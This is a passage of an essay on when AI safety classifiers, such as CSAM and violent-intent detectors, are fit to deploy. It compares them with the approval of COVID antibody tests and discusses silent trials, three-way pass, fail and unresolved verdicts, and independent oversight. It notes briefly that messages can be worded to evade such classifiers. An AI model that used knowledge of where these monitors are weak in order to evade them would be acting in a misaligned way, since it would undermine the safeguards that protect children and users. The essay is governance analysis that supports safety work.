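The comparison with safety classifiers also fails in several ways. MedTech Dive reports that false claims and falsified data were much more common among antibody tests than among tests for active infection, and that more of the companies were reselling other manufacturers' products. The documented weaknesses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers are mostly missing information, which is a different problem from fraud. A laboratory can check an antibody test against blood samples from people known to have had the disease, but nobody has a collection of messages from people known to have harmful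 intentions. Unlike blood samples, messages can also be worded to avoid detection. Delay also has different consequences. Someone without an antibody test could still take precautions, but a child in an undetected abuse image may remain in danger.

### One declaration, several verdicts

The chatbot company looking for users who plan to kill someone has 10,090 flags, 90 of them correct. Reading them all would take 840 hours, roughly a month's work for five full-time reviewers, which a large company could easily afford. If it instead suspended every flagged account automatically, it would suspend about 10,000 harmless users, assuming each conversation came from a different person.

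Nothing in the declaration has changed between those two uses. The gate should therefore give a verdict on each use:

| Use of the score | What matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing conversations for people to read | The company can read all the flags | Pass |
| Suspending accounts automatically | Precision is 0.9% | Fail |
| Publishing the share of flagged conversations as the rate of murder plans | The flagged share is about 100 times the true rate | Fail |
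| Skipping other safeguards when there is no flag | Recall was 18 out of 20, so it could be 70% or 97% | Unresolved |

Much of the disagreement over the strict rule disappears if a failed part blocks only the uses that depend on it. Critics often have in mind a rule that blocks every use of the classifier. That would be a bad rule here, because the company would lose 90 real warnings to prevent suspensions it could simply forbid. The remaining disagreement is about whether people will keep reviewing the flags, since a company with a backlog of 10,000 will be tempted to automate the next step.

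### Silent trials and temporary approval

In a silent trial, the company runs the classifier on live messages and records the scores without acting on them. A one-month trial would have produced the 10,090 flags. Since the company knows that murder plans are extremely rare, it would have learned that automatic suspension was unacceptable before anyone lost an account.

Silent trials can't test how people will try to evade a classifier or whether reviewers will defer to its scores, because the classifier has no visible effect and reviewers never see the scores. Staff who read a sample of the flags may also find a credible plan to kill someone, and it would be wrong to keep quiet for the sake of the trial. The company needs to decide in advance who reads the flags and what would make them act.

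According to *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, the World Health Organization similarly recommended that laboratories use rapid antibody tests only for research, and not for decisions about patients, until evidence supported other uses. Researchers could therefore learn how well the tests worked without patients having to rely on them.

Temporary approval goes further, because people act on the results. The conditions for American emergency authorisation would suit a safety classifier quite well. Authorisation requires that a product "may be effective", that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available. OpenAI's image classifier could have qualified on these terms. Its approval would come up for review once another vendor documented a classifier without the gap.

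An end date helps only if it triggers some action. Hospitals kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after a better version came out, and a company whose review queue depends on a classifier will find it hard to switch off. Use should therefore stop on the end date unless somebody signs a renewal based on new results.

### A verdict of "unresolved"

Most gates offer only pass or fail, so reviewers must treat missing evidence as one or the other. In *Beyond survivorship bias*, Dunn and Beltran (2026) propose REGARD, a framework with a third verdict for models that predict whether a potential drug will be harmful.

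Chemists have long discarded suspicious-looking molecules before fully testing them, so safety models have few such molecules to learn from. AI systems that design drugs now propose them again. In a hypothetical example from the paper, one suspect class makes up 8% of past proposals, 1% of the molecules that reached full testing, and 15% of a new system's proposals. The safety model may still be as accurate on its old test set, but it now has to score many more molecules of a kind it was rarely trained on. Statistically reweighting the old data cannot supply results for a type of molecule that nobody ever tested.

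A platform that replaces an old word filter with a classifier could have the same problem. If the filter blocked every message containing certain words, the platform never learned what those messages would have led to. If the classifier is trained on the messages that got through, its training data contains little evidence about the messages that will arrive once the filter is gone.

REGARD checks whether past safety decisions removed the relevant evidence, whether the new process returns to the affected area, and whether the model's output will have serious consequences. If all three are true, the model needs extra evidence or less authority. If any one is definitely false, that requirement no longer applies, though this doesn't show that a molecule is safe. Any other combination counts as unknown. A separate test checks whether the old rule also protected people in a way that nothing has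 replaced, since new data about molecules wouldn't restore that protection.

A deployment gate can use the same three-way logic. The classifier fails if it definitely fails any required part, and it passes if it succeeds on every part. Any other result is unresolved, and the company limits what the score can decide. Dunn and Beltran suggest that the model abstain, refer cases to experts or act only with independent confirmation, with tighter limits where mistakes are worse.

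Confirmation is useful only if the second method makes different mistakes from the first. Dunn and Beltran cite a study by Shinozawa and colleagues of 51 drug candidates that a company had abandoned because of liver toxicity. One laboratory test detected a problem in 23 of them, another in 33, and the two together in 38. A platform that ran two image classifiers would benefit in the same way if they missed different images, but very little if both performed poorly on images of Black children.

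REGARD is still an untested proposal. Dunn and Beltran have planned an experiment comparing decisions made with and without the history of discarded molecules, and they accept that a precise finding of no benefit should narrow or end the extra requirements.

Vendors could also become content to remain "unresolved". OpenAI would fail a requirement that every group reach at least 80%, while a vendor that measured nothing would be unresolved. For any given use, an unmeasured group should therefore bring at least the same restrictions as a measured shortfall, and an unresolved verdict should become a fail after a fixed period. ROOST's review tool, Coop, already puts some pressure on vendors by showing a model card for every connected classifier, with empty fields where the vendor has supplied nothing.

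### Who should hold the gate

OpenAI decided for itself that its image classifier was ready, and the model card has a section on how it chose the version to launch. Developers know their classifiers best and can test them soonest, but they also gain from a launch. A platform that buys a classifier knows its users and how the classifier's mistakes would affect them. But it may want to deploy the classifier to cut reviewers' hours, and a small platform can't measure recall for rare harms.

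The antibody tests show why someone other than the manufacturer should check the results. Emergency authorisation at first relied largely on manufacturers' data, and some bad tests were authorised. The FDA withdrew authorisation for Chembio's test in June 2020, after the National Cancer Institute ran its own evaluation. A second company, AutoBio, had lost its authorisation by December, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. Shuren and Stenzel wrote that the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform authorisation decisions, and they recommended setting up such evaluations before the next outbreak.

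Child safety could soon have something comparable. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM classifiers, and ROOST has begun research into how accurate the existing tools are. ROOST would need to keep its testing separate from its partnerships, because it helped OpenAI launch one of the classifiers.

A public regulator could instead decide whether to block deployment, but regulators respond to pressure too. On 31 March 2020, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy antibody tests rapidly. Nine days later, the chair of a House subcommittee complained to the FDA about fraudulent tests. In August, the health department, which oversees the FDA, removed the agency's power to require prior review of tests that laboratories develop for their own use.

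It makes most sense to divide the job according to what each party can know and what is at stake. The developer should answer for what the score measures and how often it errs. For each use, a named person at the platform, other than the manager whose costs the classifier would reduce, should decide whether those errors are acceptable. Where a mistake could lead to a police report or leave a child in danger, an outside body should check the evidence before the use begins, though it needn't publish everything it sees. Dunn and Beltran would let authorised auditors examine confidential records, and would record every decision to expand, restrict or suspend a use and who made it.

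Whoever decides whether a classifier can be deployed must also be able to stop its use later. OpenAI can cut off a customer's access to its image classifier within minutes, but it can't take back the gpt-oss-safeguard models from people who have downloaded them. Similarly, the FDA's new policy didn't bring back the antibody tests already in use. The checks before a release that can't be reversed therefore have to be stricter.
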